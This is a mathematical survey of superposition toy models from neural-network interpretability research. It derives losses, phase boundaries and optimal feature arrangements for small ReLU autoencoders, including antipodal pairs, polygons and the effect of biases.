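# Analytic and Statistical-Physics Theories of Superposition Toy Models

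## What is a superposition toy model, and what would it mean to solve one?

A superposition toy model is a small artificial neural network that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter list and then reconstructs the long one. Each number in the long list is the strength of one feature, a property of the input that is usually absent, such as the mention of a particular person in a text. The network has fewer internal dimensions than features, so it cannot give every feature its own dimension. Superposition means representing more features than dimensions by using overlapping directions.

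Superposition toy models come from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal parts of trained networks compute. Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated properties, and superposition is a leading explanation. Nobody has the true list of a language model's features to check that explanation against, but in a toy model the experimenter chooses the features, so the list is known.

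### The model and its data

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the version that most later theory studies. It has n features and m hidden dimensions, where m, also called the width, is smaller than n. The input x is a column of n numbers giving the strength of each feature. A matrix W with m rows and n columns turns x into the hidden vector h = Wx. Column i of W, written w_i, is the feature vector of feature i, so h is the sum of the feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

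The transpose of the same matrix then maps h back to n numbers. The network adds a constant b_i, the bias, to each of them and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is therefore

x' = ReLU(W^T W x + b).

Training adjusts W and b to minimize the expected value of Σ I_i (x_i − x'_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i. In much of the theory, all importances equal one.

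The inputs are artificial, and each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. High sparsity means small p. An active feature has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With n features, the expected number of active ones is E = np, so 10,000 features with p = 0.005 give an average of 50 active features per input. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and name exponential and power-law strengths as natural alternatives.

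The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. The feature vectors have length one and are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has inner product −1/2. If the biases are zero and only the first feature is active, with strength 0.8, the three readouts before the ReLU are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. The two negative values are interference from the active feature in the readouts of the absent ones. The ReLU sets both to zero, so the reconstruction is exact.

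It fails when two or more features are active at once. With strengths 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the readouts are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7, and the squared error after the ReLU is 0.25. If all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the hidden vector is zero, as it is for an empty input. But at p = 0.01, only about one non-empty input in a hundred has more than one active feature.

Positive interference is harder to remove. If five features sit at the corners of a regular pentagon, again with one active at 0.8, its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, receive +0.25 each, and the ReLU lets that through. A bias of −0.25 cancels the leak but also lowers the readout of the active feature to 0.55. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks compromise, with slightly negative biases and feature vectors a little longer than one to make up for the lost signal.

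### The linear baseline

Without the ReLU the whole problem has a textbook answer, and superposition gains nothing. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, give a short proof for identical features with strengths symmetric about zero. Write A for W^T W and v for the variance of a single feature. The expected error is v times

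n − Σ (2λ_i − λ_i²),

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of A. Since W has only m rows, at most m eigenvalues differ from zero. Each term 2λ − λ² is at most 1, a value it reaches at λ = 1. So the error cannot fall below v(n − m). The argument carries over to positive strengths once the network has a bias, because the bias can restore the mean of every feature and leaves only the variance to reconstruct.

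Each extra dimension thus removes exactly one feature's worth of error. The best linear network performs principal component analysis, the standard method of compressing data by keeping the directions along which they vary most. When importances differ, it keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. Overlap between features never lowers a linear network's error, but it can match the optimum when all features are identical. In two dimensions, for example, three vectors at 120 degrees to each other, each with squared length 2/3, give the same error as keeping two features and dropping the third.

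Elhage and colleagues describe the linear case as a contest between two terms:

Σ I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i · w_j)².

The first sum shrinks as more features get vectors of length one. The second measures interference, and positive and negative overlaps increase it equally. The ReLU breaks that symmetry, since negative interference adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active.

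Both networks were trained on 20 features with 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network kept the five most important features. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As features became active less often, it began to store the less important ones in antipodal pairs, in which two feature vectors point in opposite directions. At high sparsity, all 20 features were in superposition.

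The benefit of the nonlinearity depends on p. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that are either 0 or 1 and share one dimension as an antipodal pair. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 99% at p = 0.01. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use the same pair to show that an arrangement without overlap is never optimal for rare independent features. If m features occupy m perpendicular directions, adding another opposite an existing one removes error of order p, because the new feature would otherwise be lost whenever it is active. The interference this introduces is only of order p², because it occurs only when both features are active.

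A theory of superposition is difficult because it has to average the ReLU, which has a kink, over a random sum of many overlaps. Which side of the kink each readout falls on also depends on the weights. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) derived a closed formula for the simplest data distribution, in which each input has exactly one active feature. Even that formula splits into separate cases depending on the sign of each overlap and its size relative to the bias.

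### Gram matrices, phases and large systems

The product W^T W is the Gram matrix of the feature vectors. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product w_i · w_j, so the diagonal holds the squared lengths of the vectors and the off-diagonal entries are their overlaps. The output depends on W only through this matrix, so rotating the hidden space doesn't change the loss. Rotation can make a neuron respond to several features, though, so mixed responses don't prove superposition. For example, if two feature vectors each lie along a different neuron's axis, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the overlap is still zero.

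If the Gram matrix W^T W were the identity, reconstruction would be perfect. But the identity has rank n and the Gram matrix has rank at most m, so some error must remain. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats W^T W as a low-rank approximation of the identity. The Welch bound gives the least overlap that n unit vectors in m dimensions can have, and arrangements called tight frames attain it in the mean-square sense. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) developed feature capacity, which uses a feature's overlaps with other features to measure the fraction of a dimension that feature occupies.

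Several other terms come from statistical physics. A phase is a range of conditions (sparsity, importance, width) over which the best representation keeps the same qualitative form, and a phase boundary is where the form changes. An order parameter is a summary number whose behaviour distinguishes the phases. Guo and colleagues use r/n, the fraction of features that the network represents, where

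r = (Σ |w_i|²)² / Σ |w_i|⁴.

If k feature vectors have the same length and the rest are zero, r equals k. As the width grows, r/n rises continuously until it reaches 1, where the phase with unrepresented features ends.

Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" for any discontinuous change in the best arrangement, including those in a network with two features and one dimension. Physicists usually reserve the term for a change that becomes sharp only in the thermodynamic limit, where the numbers of features and dimensions go to infinity with their ratios controlled. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) showed why that limit helps. They trained networks of increasing size, up to 8,192 features, on identical features. As the networks grew, the diagonal entries of the matrix from input to readout became more alike, as did the biases and the amount of interference each feature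 received. A few averages could therefore replace millions of separate weights in the analysis.

However, a system can become large in more than one way, and a formula derived in one limit may fail in another. Cowsik and colleagues hold m/n and p fixed, so the number of active features grows with n. Guo and colleagues need E and m to be large but both far smaller than n.

### Four meanings of "solved"

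Strictly, solving the model means finding the W and b with the lowest loss for given n, m, p and importances, and proving that nothing does better. Call such a result an *exact minimum*. The solution to the linear baseline is one. With the ReLU, such results are scarce, and it is easy to mistake weaker ones for them. Chen and colleagues proved that, in two hidden dimensions, regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. With six features, a hexagon and a pentagon that leaves one feature out are both critical points, but the pentagon is not the minimum because its loss is 0.069 and the hexagon's is 0.048.

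A *candidate comparison* starts from a short list of plausible arrangements, computes the loss of each exactly and picks the one with the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues drew their first phase diagram this way. For two features in one dimension, they compared three arrangements: keep the first feature, keep the second, or store both as an antipodal pair. Even when the losses are exact, this method can miss the best arrangement if it isn't on the list. For three features in two dimensions, they compared four arrangements but left out the one that puts all three features in joint superposition, the triangle in the worked example above.

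An *ansatz* is an assumed form for a solution. Cowsik and colleagues assume that every feature has the same diagonal entry a and the same bias b, and that its interference is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, so the loss depends only on a, b and σ. Guo and colleagues assume that r features are represented with a common length and a common bias, and set all other feature vectors to zero, which also leaves three parameters. Results from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique for averaging over random systems, also rest on an ansatz.

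An ansatz gives the true minimum only if the best weights have the assumed form and the approximations are accurate. Researchers usually check this by comparing the predictions with trained networks. Cowsik and colleagues found essentially the same loss in both. Guo and colleagues used 10,000 features, with 50 active on average, and their predicted loss was slightly higher than that of the trained networks once every feature had a vector. They attribute the gap to finite size, and also note that a Gaussian overestimates the interference large enough to leak through the ReLU.

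*Bounds* place the lowest loss between two values without finding the minimiser. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner did this for a variant of the standard model that has no bias and replaces the ReLU with an odd power, t^k. They bounded how far the network can reduce the loss below that of an all-zero output. When n exceeds m^k and p is at most about m^(−k), the best reduction is of order p·m^k, compared with order p·m without overlap. For a cubic activation, superposition therefore multiplies the benefit by a factor of order m². The proof covers every possible W, which an ansatz cannot do, but it leaves the constants unspecified, and for larger p the upper and lower bounds no longer match.

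Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a bound for a goal other than minimising squared error. They set all feature strengths to 1 and require only that the output be non-zero for exactly the active features. They show that suitable weights achieve this with high probability for E up to order m/log n. The result does not establish which weights minimise the squared error.

Trained networks provide another kind of evidence. The true minimum loss is no higher than the loss of any trained network, so a network with a loss below the predicted minimum refutes the prediction. Agreement is weaker evidence, because training can get stuck above the true minimum. With five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to fit each network several times and keep the best run to get clean results.

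### Notation

This report uses n, m, p and E as defined above, but the literature has no common notation. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, uses m for the number of features and n for the number of dimensions, the reverse of the usage here. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, store the feature vectors as the rows of W, so their Gram matrix is W W^T. The meaning of "sparsity" also varies. Elhage and colleagues use it for the probability S = 1 − p that a feature is absent, while Ivanitskiy and colleagues use it for the number of active features, which is small when the input is sparse.

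| Work | Features | Width | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | n | m | S = 1 − p; loss summed over features |
| Guo and colleagues | n | m | strengths from 0 to 2; loss divided by n |
| Liu and colleagues | n | m | strengths from 0 to 2; loss summed |
| Cowsik and colleagues | n_s | n_d | separate input and output matrices; W is their product |
| Chen and colleagues | c | r | n counts training samples; one active feature per input |
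| Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner | n | d | m is the exponent of the activation |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | n | d | strengths all equal to 1 |
| Shi and colleagues | d | m | |
| Scherlis and colleagues | p | d or D | quadratic activation and a single output |

Loss values need converting as well. Doubling all strengths and biases doubles the output, so a loss for strengths between 0 and 2 is four times the loss for strengths between 0 and 1. For example, a network with n = 10,000 and E = 50 that represents nothing and outputs the mean of every feature has a loss of 0.0066 in the convention of Guo and colleagues, 66 in that of Liu and colleagues, and 17 in that of Elhage and colleagues with equal importances. The best W is the same in all three conventions, but the growth laws differ because a loss that stays constant per feature grows in proportion to n when summed.

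## What is the best representation of two or three features?

The smallest toy model that can show superposition has two features and one hidden dimension. Its weights are two numbers, w_1 and w_2, and the hidden state is a single number, h = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2. Without biases, the two outputs are ReLU(w_1 h) and ReLU(w_2 h). The average loss is then simple enough to work out by hand.

### Two equally important features

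Exactly one feature is active with probability 2p(1 − p), and both are active with probability p². The strength of an active feature is uniform between 0 and 1, so its mean square is 1/3. We compare three choices of weights.

With weights (1, 0), the model uses the dimension only for the first feature. It reconstructs that feature exactly and always outputs zero for the second, so the loss is the average of x_2², which is p/3.

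The weights (1, −1) form an opposed (antipodal) pair. The outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1), so reconstruction is exact whenever at most one feature is active. If both are active, the output for the stronger feature is too low by the strength of the weaker one, and the output for the weaker feature is zero, so both errors equal the smaller strength. The smaller of two uniform random numbers has mean square 1/6, so the loss is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

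The weights (1, 1)/√2 form an aligned pair. Both outputs are the average (x_1 + x_2)/2, so each is off by half the difference between the strengths, and the total squared error is (x_1 − x_2)²/2. Its mean is 1/6 when one feature is active and 1/12 when both are. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

2p(1 − p)/6 + p²/12 = p/3 − p²/4.

At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0333 for dropping a feature, 0.0033 for the opposed pair and 0.0308 for the aligned pair. Dropping a feature is never best, because the aligned pair has a lower loss for every p, as does the opposed pair for every p below 1. The aligned pair has a lower loss than the opposed pair when p/3 − p²/4 < p²/3, that is, when p > 4/7, or about 0.571.

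The aligned pair never produces a negative number, so the ReLU has no effect and the network is effectively linear. Its loss equals the variance of one feature, which is the lowest loss a linear network can reach with two features and one dimension. So 4/7 is also the point at which this opposed pair stops having a lower loss than the best linear network.

The same threshold appears when the opposed pair is fixed and only the readout varies. The linear ceiling that Shi and colleagues found for on/off features, half of each feature's variance, holds for uniform strengths too: x_1 − x_2 has twice the variance of either feature, so its squared correlation with each is 1/2. With the ReLU, the losses above give an explained share, R², of

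R² = 1 − 2p/(4 − 3p),

which is 0.995 at p = 0.01, 0.95 at p = 0.1, and 1/2 at p = 4/7. On/off features fall to 1/2 sooner, at p = 1/3. Two of them active together cancel completely, whereas two uniform strengths usually leave a difference that still carries some information.

### When one feature matters more

If the second feature has importance I and the first keeps importance 1, the loss of the opposed pair becomes (1 + I)p²/6, because each feature has an average squared error of p²/6.

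| Arrangement | Weights | Loss, equal importance | Loss, second feature has importance I |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | (1, 0) | p/3 | I p/3 |
| Second feature only | (0, 1) | p/3 | p/3 |
| Opposed pair | (1, −1) | p²/3 | (1 + I) p²/6 |
| Aligned pair | (1, 1)/√2 | p/3 − p²/4 | (1 + I)(p/6 − p²/8) |

The opposed pair beats dropping the second feature when (1 + I)p < 2I, and it beats dropping the first when (1 + I)p < 2. Together these give a window:

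p/(2 − p) < I < (2 − p)/p.

At p = 0.1 the range of I is about 0.05 to 19, so two rare features can share a dimension even if one is almost twenty times as important as the other. At p = 0.5 the range is only 1/3 to 3, and it shrinks to I = 1 as p approaches 1. The choice between the opposed and aligned pairs doesn't depend on I, because importance multiplies both losses by the same factor, (1 + I)/2.

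The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* used computer algebra to obtain the same losses for the opposed pair and the two dedicated arrangements. It then added weight decay, a penalty of λ(w_1² + w_2²). The penalty is 2λ for the opposed pair and λ for a dedicated feature, so at equal importance the opposed pair beats a dedicated feature only if λ < p(1 − p)/3. For rare features this limit is close to p/3, and above p/3 a dedicated feature does worse than storing nothing. A fixed penalty therefore removes superposition once features are rare enough. In the post's trained networks, both weights went to zero when sparsity and the penalty were high.

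### The phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying both the second feature's importance, from 0.1 to 10, and p, from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They coloured the resulting diagram by the length of the second feature's vector and by whether it overlapped with the first. The theoretical diagram shows which of three candidates has the lowest loss: representing only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions.

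The two diagrams broadly agree. In both, superposition needs sparsity and appears where the importances are not too different. By the window formula, the opposed pair should be the best representation across the whole plotted range of importances once p is below 2/11, or about 0.18. The main visible difference is that the trained diagram is blurry around the triple point, where the three regions meet. The blog post's own trained diagram was also close to its theoretical one but not identical.

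Elhage and colleagues call the change first-order, a term from physics for transitions like freezing. The lowest loss is continuous, but its slope jumps because the loss curves of two arrangements cross. At p = 0.1, the loss from dropping the second feature rises by 0.033 per unit of importance, while the opposed pair's loss rises by 0.0017. The curves cross near I = 0.05, where the slope of the lowest loss falls by a factor of twenty and the second weight jumps from 0 to −1.

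However, comparing a few fixed candidates almost inevitably produces jumps, because the comparison includes no intermediate weights. The theoretical diagram alone therefore can't establish that the true minimum jumps. Establishing this requires the loss for every pair of weights.

### The exact loss without biases

Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, calculated that loss in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. He treated absent features as spikes of probability at zero and replaced the ReLU by integrating only over inputs for which its argument is positive. This gave a formula for the whole loss surface of the bias-free model, so he could find its minima directly instead of choosing among candidates.

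Many of the minima resembled the three candidates, but one did not. When both features are important and often active, the best weights are close to the aligned pair. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime, because the network gives both features nearly the same weight and cannot distinguish them. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this could happen without correlations between the features.

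McGrath also found that the change from the opposed pair to the confused regime appears discontinuous, but that other changes are smooth. McGrath explained the blur around the triple point by noting that the best weights can drift as sparsity varies.

For equal importances, conference slides by Gerraty (2023), *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, give the minima in closed form. The aligned pair keeps the weights (1, 1)/√2 at every p. The opposed pair does slightly better with longer vectors, whose squared length is

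(8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p).

This is only 1.014 at p = 0.1, where it lowers the loss by less than half a percent. The two losses now cross at p ≈ 0.582 instead of 0.571. Among all weights without biases, the opposed pair is the global minimum below this crossing, and the aligned pair is the global minimum above it.

Both pairs remain local minima at every p between 0 and 1, so training can get stuck at the worse one. To get from one pair to the other, a weight has to change sign, and the loss is at least p/3 whenever either weight is zero. At p = 0.1, a network at the aligned pair has a loss of 0.0308, which would have to rise to at least 0.0333 before it could fall to 0.0033. Small gradient steps won't produce that increase. McGrath likewise warned that, near a transition, far fewer starting points may lead to the global minimum than to a worse one. The phase diagram averages over several trained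 networks, which could blur it further if they ended in different minima.

With unequal importances, the exact dedicated arrangement (1, 0) is never optimal in the bias-free model. Changing the weights to (1, ε), for small positive ε, lowers the loss by about I p² ε/2, while the added interference raises it only by order ε². The second output then contains a small multiple of x_1, which is a poor guess for x_2 but better than zero when both features are active. As the second feature becomes more important, its weight can grow smoothly. When both features are always active, the best ratio w_2/w_1 is about 0.26 at I = 0.1 and 0.88 at I = 0.5.

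The jump into superposition survives when the lengths are free, but it becomes smaller. Take p small, set I = κp, and use the weights (1, −ε). To leading order the loss is

p² [ κ(1 − ε²)²/3 + ε²/3 − ε³/6 ].

The first term is the error on the second feature when it is active alone. The other two are the interference it causes in the first output when both are active. For small κ the minimum is at ε = 0. At κ = (2 + √2)/8 ≈ 0.427, a second minimum at ε = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586 becomes equally low. So the second weight jumps from roughly 0 to −0.586 when I reaches 0.427p, and then moves smoothly towards −1. The fixed candidates correctly give a first-order transition, but they put the boundary slightly too high, at I ≈ p/2, and make the jump too large.

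### What biases change

The standard toy model has biases, which matter most for a feature that the network drops. A bias lets the network output the feature's mean, p/2, instead of zero, which reduces the error from p/3 to the variance, p/3 − p²/4. This equals the loss of the aligned pair, so at equal importance the aligned pair is no better than dropping a feature. The faint copy of x_1 also stops helping, because x_1 carries no information about how far x_2 is from its mean. The confused regime is therefore largely a result of leaving out the biases.

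Shi and colleagues make the same point about their on/off example. If a dropped feature is read as zero, the opposed pair wins for p below 1/2. If it is read as its mean, the threshold falls to 1/3. For uniform strengths, giving the dropped feature its mean narrows the importance window to

2p/(4 − 5p) < I < (4 − 5p)/(2p),

provided the opposed pair still has weights (1, −1) and no biases. At p = 0.1 this barely matters, as the window runs from 0.057 to 17.5. But it now closes at p = 4/7 instead of p = 1.

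With biases, the opposed pair still beats dropping a feature at p = 4/7. A pair with squared lengths of 0.75 and biases of 0.15 has a loss of 0.097, compared with 0.109 for dropping. Dropping one of two equally important features is never optimal for any p below 1. With weights (1, −1)/√2 and both biases set to p/2, the loss before the ReLU equals the variance of one feature, the same as for dropping. The ReLU then lowers the loss by replacing negative outputs with zero, which is closer to the true strengths because those are never negative. This proof doesn't identify the best weights and biases, and the improvement is tiny when p is close to 1.

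Consistent with this, the notebook *Even Smaller Models of Superposition* trained small ReLU networks with biases on two equally important features and obtained opposed weights at p = 0.2, where only 4% of inputs have both features active. When both features were always active, the networks behaved much like linear ones, for which many directions give nearly the same loss.

If every input has exactly one active feature, as in Chen and colleagues' exact formula, the opposed pair has zero loss, so it is a global minimum. The two-feature problem is difficult only because both features can be active in the same input.

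The activation function also matters. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the phase diagrams and reported in another comment on the original paper that they look quite different with other activation functions. The quadratic model has its own rule for dividing dimensions.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues repeated the comparison with three features and two dimensions. Two features have importance 1 and the third, the extra feature, has importance I. There are four candidates, and with unit vectors and no biases their losses follow from the two-feature results:

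- dropping the extra feature costs I p/3;
- dropping one of the other two costs p/3;
- pairing the extra feature with one of the others costs (1 + I)p²/6;
- pairing the other two, so that the extra feature has its own dimension, costs p²/3.

For p below 1, dropping one of the original two features is never optimal, because putting both in one dimension gives a lower loss. The best of the other three candidates depends on p and the extra feature's importance, I. Below I = p/(2 − p), the best representation drops the extra feature. Between that value and I = 1, the extra feature shares a dimension with one of the original two. Above I = 1, it has its own dimension and the original two share the other. The boundary at I = 1 is the same for every p, because pairing the two least important features adds the least loss. Both boundaries are first-order, because two loss curves cross at each.

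Elhage and colleagues took the diagrams as evidence of a real phase change between strategies, but noted that larger models have a much more complex structure. Unlike the exact two-feature results, this calculation only ranks its four candidates. It leaves out aligned pairs and the triangle, which is easiest to compare with the others when features are very rare. In the bias-free model with three equally important features, one dedicated feature and one aligned pair have a combined loss of p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the loss of any of the four candidates when p is above 4/7.

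## What does the loss become when features are very rare?

The two-feature losses came from sorting inputs by how many features are active, and the same sorting works for any number of features. The probability that a given set of k features is active and the rest are inactive is p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), so the loss becomes a series in p. If features are rare enough, most non-empty inputs have a single active feature, and the term for those inputs determines which arrangements can be optimal. Elhage and colleagues wrote down that term but not the later ones.

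### One active feature

Take zero biases and equal importances. An empty input then causes no error. If only feature i is active, with strength v, the network reads it as |w_i|² v and reads every other feature j as ReLU(w_i · w_j) v. Every error is proportional to v, so to first order in p the loss is

p E[v²] × Σ_i [ (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i · w_j)² ].

When strengths are uniformly distributed, E[v²] is 1/3. A feature with no vector adds exactly 1 to the sum over i.

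The loss is like the energy of a physical system. The first term acts like a spring that pulls every vector towards length one. The second repels vectors that are at acute angles to each other, and is zero at 90 degrees or more.

Elhage and colleagues compared this with the physicist J. J. Thomson's 1904 problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves to minimise their electrostatic energy. The resemblance is closest in a special case that *Math for AI safety* spells out, where each input has one active feature, all features are equally important, biases are zero and feature vectors have unit length, so the springs drop out and only the repulsion remains. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, groups of features formed several shapes that solve Thomson's problem, including tetrahedra and square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted by 45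 degrees).

But electrons repel each other at every distance, so three of them on a circle always form an equilateral triangle, whereas three unit feature vectors in a plane have zero loss whenever no two of them form an acute angle. Electrons also have to stay on the sphere, and their energy becomes infinite if two of them meet. A feature vector can shrink to zero, which adds 1 to the loss, and two unit vectors pointing the same way add only 2.

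### Why 2m features fit without interference

The loss is zero if all vectors have length one and no two form an acute angle. In m dimensions, at most 2m non-zero vectors can satisfy the angle condition, and m pairs of opposite vectors on perpendicular axes reach that limit.

To see why there can't be more, pick one of the vectors, u, and remove from each of the others its component along u. For two of these vectors, a and b, the inner product changes from a · b to

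a · b − (a · u)(b · u)/|u|².

Neither a · u nor b · u is positive, so their product is at least zero and the inner product can't increase. The remaining vectors still have no acute angles between them, and they now lie in m − 1 dimensions. At most one of them has become zero, because only a vector pointing opposite to u can do so, and two such vectors would point the same way. So each dimension accounts for at most two vectors.

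Rankin proved this limit. *On Order and Rank of Graphs* (2012) quotes his theorem along with a stricter version, in which every angle must exceed 90 degrees and the maximum falls to m + 1. Any larger set without acute angles must therefore contain right angles. In *Uniquely optimal codes of low complexity are symmetric*, Cox, King and colleagues (2020) described the structure of such sets with between m + 2 and 2m vectors. The vectors split into mutually perpendicular groups. Apart from possible leftover vectors that are linearly independent, each group has one more vector than it has dimensions, such as an opposed pair on a line or three vectors in a plane. A set of exactly 2m vectors must consist of m opposed pairs.

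This helps explain why the average number of features per dimension stayed at two over a wide range of sparsities in the 400-feature networks that Elhage and colleagues trained. With up to two features per dimension, interference raises the loss only when two or more features are active together, but with more than two, some interference occurs even when a feature is active alone.

### Two active features

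For up to 2m features, many arrangements have zero first-order cost, so the p² term has to choose between them. Suppose two active features have strengths u and v, and their unit vectors have inner product −c, with c between 0 and 1. Neither vector forms an acute angle with any other, so the ReLU still sets all absent features to zero. The first active feature has readout ReLU(u − cv), which is too low by the smaller of u and cv. The error on the other is the smaller of v and cu. Averaging the squared errors over uniform strengths gives a loss for the pair of

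p² c² (2 − c)/3.

A perpendicular pair of vectors has c = 0 and adds nothing to the loss. An opposed pair has c = 1 and adds p²/3, as in the two-feature calculation. A pair at 120 degrees has c = 1/2 and adds p²/8.

Three features in two dimensions can therefore form an opposed pair with a dedicated third vector, at a loss of p²/3, or a triangle, at a loss of 3p²/8. Inputs with all three features active widen the gap, since the triangle's exact loss is 3p²/8 + p³/8 while the other arrangement's stays at p²/3. The triangle is a shallow local minimum, and the opposed pair with a dedicated vector has the lowest p² term of any arrangement of three unit vectors without an acute angle.

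Adjusting the lengths, angles and biases doesn't change this ranking when p is small. A small departure δ from the arrangement with zero loss at order p adds at least order pδ² to the loss and can reduce it by at most order p²δ. The best δ is therefore at most of order p, and the resulting reduction in loss is at most of order p³.

Elhage and colleagues described the equilateral triangle as the optimal arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features, which is true if the features are either 0 or 1 but not if their strengths are uniformly distributed. When both features in an opposed pair are 1, both are lost, so the loss is 2p², compared with 3p²/2 for the triangle. With uniformly distributed strengths, the opposed pair usually preserves part of the stronger feature, which makes its loss lower than the triangle's. The first-order loss depends on the strengths only through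 E[v²], but the choice between arrangements with zero first-order loss depends on the whole distribution.

The same formula covers larger groups. If k + 1 unit vectors form a regular simplex in k dimensions (a pair, triangle, tetrahedron and so on), every pair of them has c = 1/k, and the group's loss is

p² [ 1/3 + (k − 1)/(6k²) ].

A group's loss is lowest for the opposed pair, at p²/3, highest for the triangle, and falls back towards p²/3 as the simplex grows. Each group saves one dimension whatever its size, so for uniform strengths, opposed pairs save dimensions with the least loss. For example, five features in three dimensions can form two opposed pairs and a dedicated vector, with a loss of 0.667p², or a triangle and an opposed pair, with a loss of 0.708p². The second shape, a triangular bipyramid, is the lowest-energy arrangement of five electrons in the Thomson problem.

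### Five and six features in two dimensions

With more than 2m features, the first-order loss cannot be zero. In two dimensions, this means five or more features. With five, one option is to arrange four vectors in a square, as two opposed pairs, and drop the fifth feature, which adds 1 to the first-order loss. Another is to arrange all five in a regular pentagon.

In a pentagon, each vector has two neighbours at 72 degrees, and the squared cosine of that angle is 0.0955. If every vector has squared length s, the cost is

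5(1 − s)² + 10 × 0.0955 s².

At s = 1 the loss is 0.955, already less than the square's. Shortening the vectors to s = 0.84 reduces interference by more than it harms the readout of the active feature, so the loss falls to 0.80.

A hexagon is much worse, because its neighbouring vectors are only 60 degrees apart. Its loss is lowest when the vectors have squared length 2/3, where it equals 2.0. A pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature has a loss of 1.80, and a square that leaves out two features has a loss of 2.0, the same as the hexagon.

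The same tie occurs at zero bias for every regular polygon with an even number of corners, k: its loss is exactly k − 4, equal to that of a square with the remaining features dropped. The polygon's vectors come in opposite pairs, so for each negative overlap that the ReLU removes, it lets through a positive one of equal size. A pentagon has no opposite pairs, and more than half of its total squared overlap comes from negative overlaps.

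### What a negative bias changes

Negative biases alter these comparisons, and they cost nothing on an empty input. Chen and colleagues give the exact one-feature loss with biases included. Write s for |w_i|², β for −b_i, and g_j for the overlap w_i · w_j. If β lies between 0 and s, feature i contributes

(1 − s)² + 3(1 − s)β + 3β² − β³/s² − β³/s + Σ (g_j − β)³/g_j,

where the sum runs over the overlaps larger than β. Smaller overlaps no longer matter. Adding up the contributions of all features gives the cost in the same units as before, and multiplying it by p/3 gives the first-order loss for uniform strengths.

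In the best pentagon, the vectors have length 1.17 and the bias is −0.28. The overlap between neighbours is then 0.42, which would add 0.18 to the loss without a bias but adds 0.007 with it. However, the network outputs zero for an active feature whose strength is below about 0.21, and 1.09 for one whose strength is 1. The pentagon's total loss still drops from 0.80 to 0.24.

| Polygon | Cost, zero bias | Cost, best negative bias | Vector length with that bias | Bias |
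|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 0.80 | 0.237 | 1.17 | −0.28 |
| Hexagon | 2.00 | 0.867 | 1.32 | −0.62 |
| Heptagon | 3.06 | 1.749 | 1.45 | −0.97 |
| Octagon | 4.00 | 2.773 | 1.55 | −1.29 |

Each dropped feature adds 1 to the loss. With biases, six features have a lower loss in a hexagon (0.867) than in a pentagon that leaves one out (1.237), whereas with zero biases the pentagon has the lower loss. For eight features, a heptagon with one feature dropped has a slightly lower loss (2.749) than an octagon.

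Beyond the octagon, Chen and colleagues checked every size from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of four and found no further critical points of this form.

Their data contain no empty inputs, where a positive bias would cause an error, so a dropped feature can use a bias equal to its mean, 1/(2n). This reduces the loss of the pentagon with one dropped feature from 1.237 to 1.112. In the standard model, setting the bias to the mean reduces the loss only by order p², so it does not affect the first-order loss.

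Elhage and colleagues trained five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. At p = 0.2 the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at p = 0.1 it stored all five as a pentagon. With equally important features and p = 0.05, they again found a pentagon. Both results fit the first-order cost. But they also remarked that their models don't arrange six independent features as a hexagon, although the hexagon has the lower cost once biases are allowed. The first-order cost ignores inputs with two active features, and these may favor the pentagon because it has fewer overlaps than the hexagon. Or training may stop at a worse arrangement.

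### How the preferred polygon depends on the amount of data

Chen and colleagues studied that second possibility with singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and biases and updates it on N training samples. The posterior gives more probability to a polygon when its loss is low and when many nearby settings have nearly the same loss.

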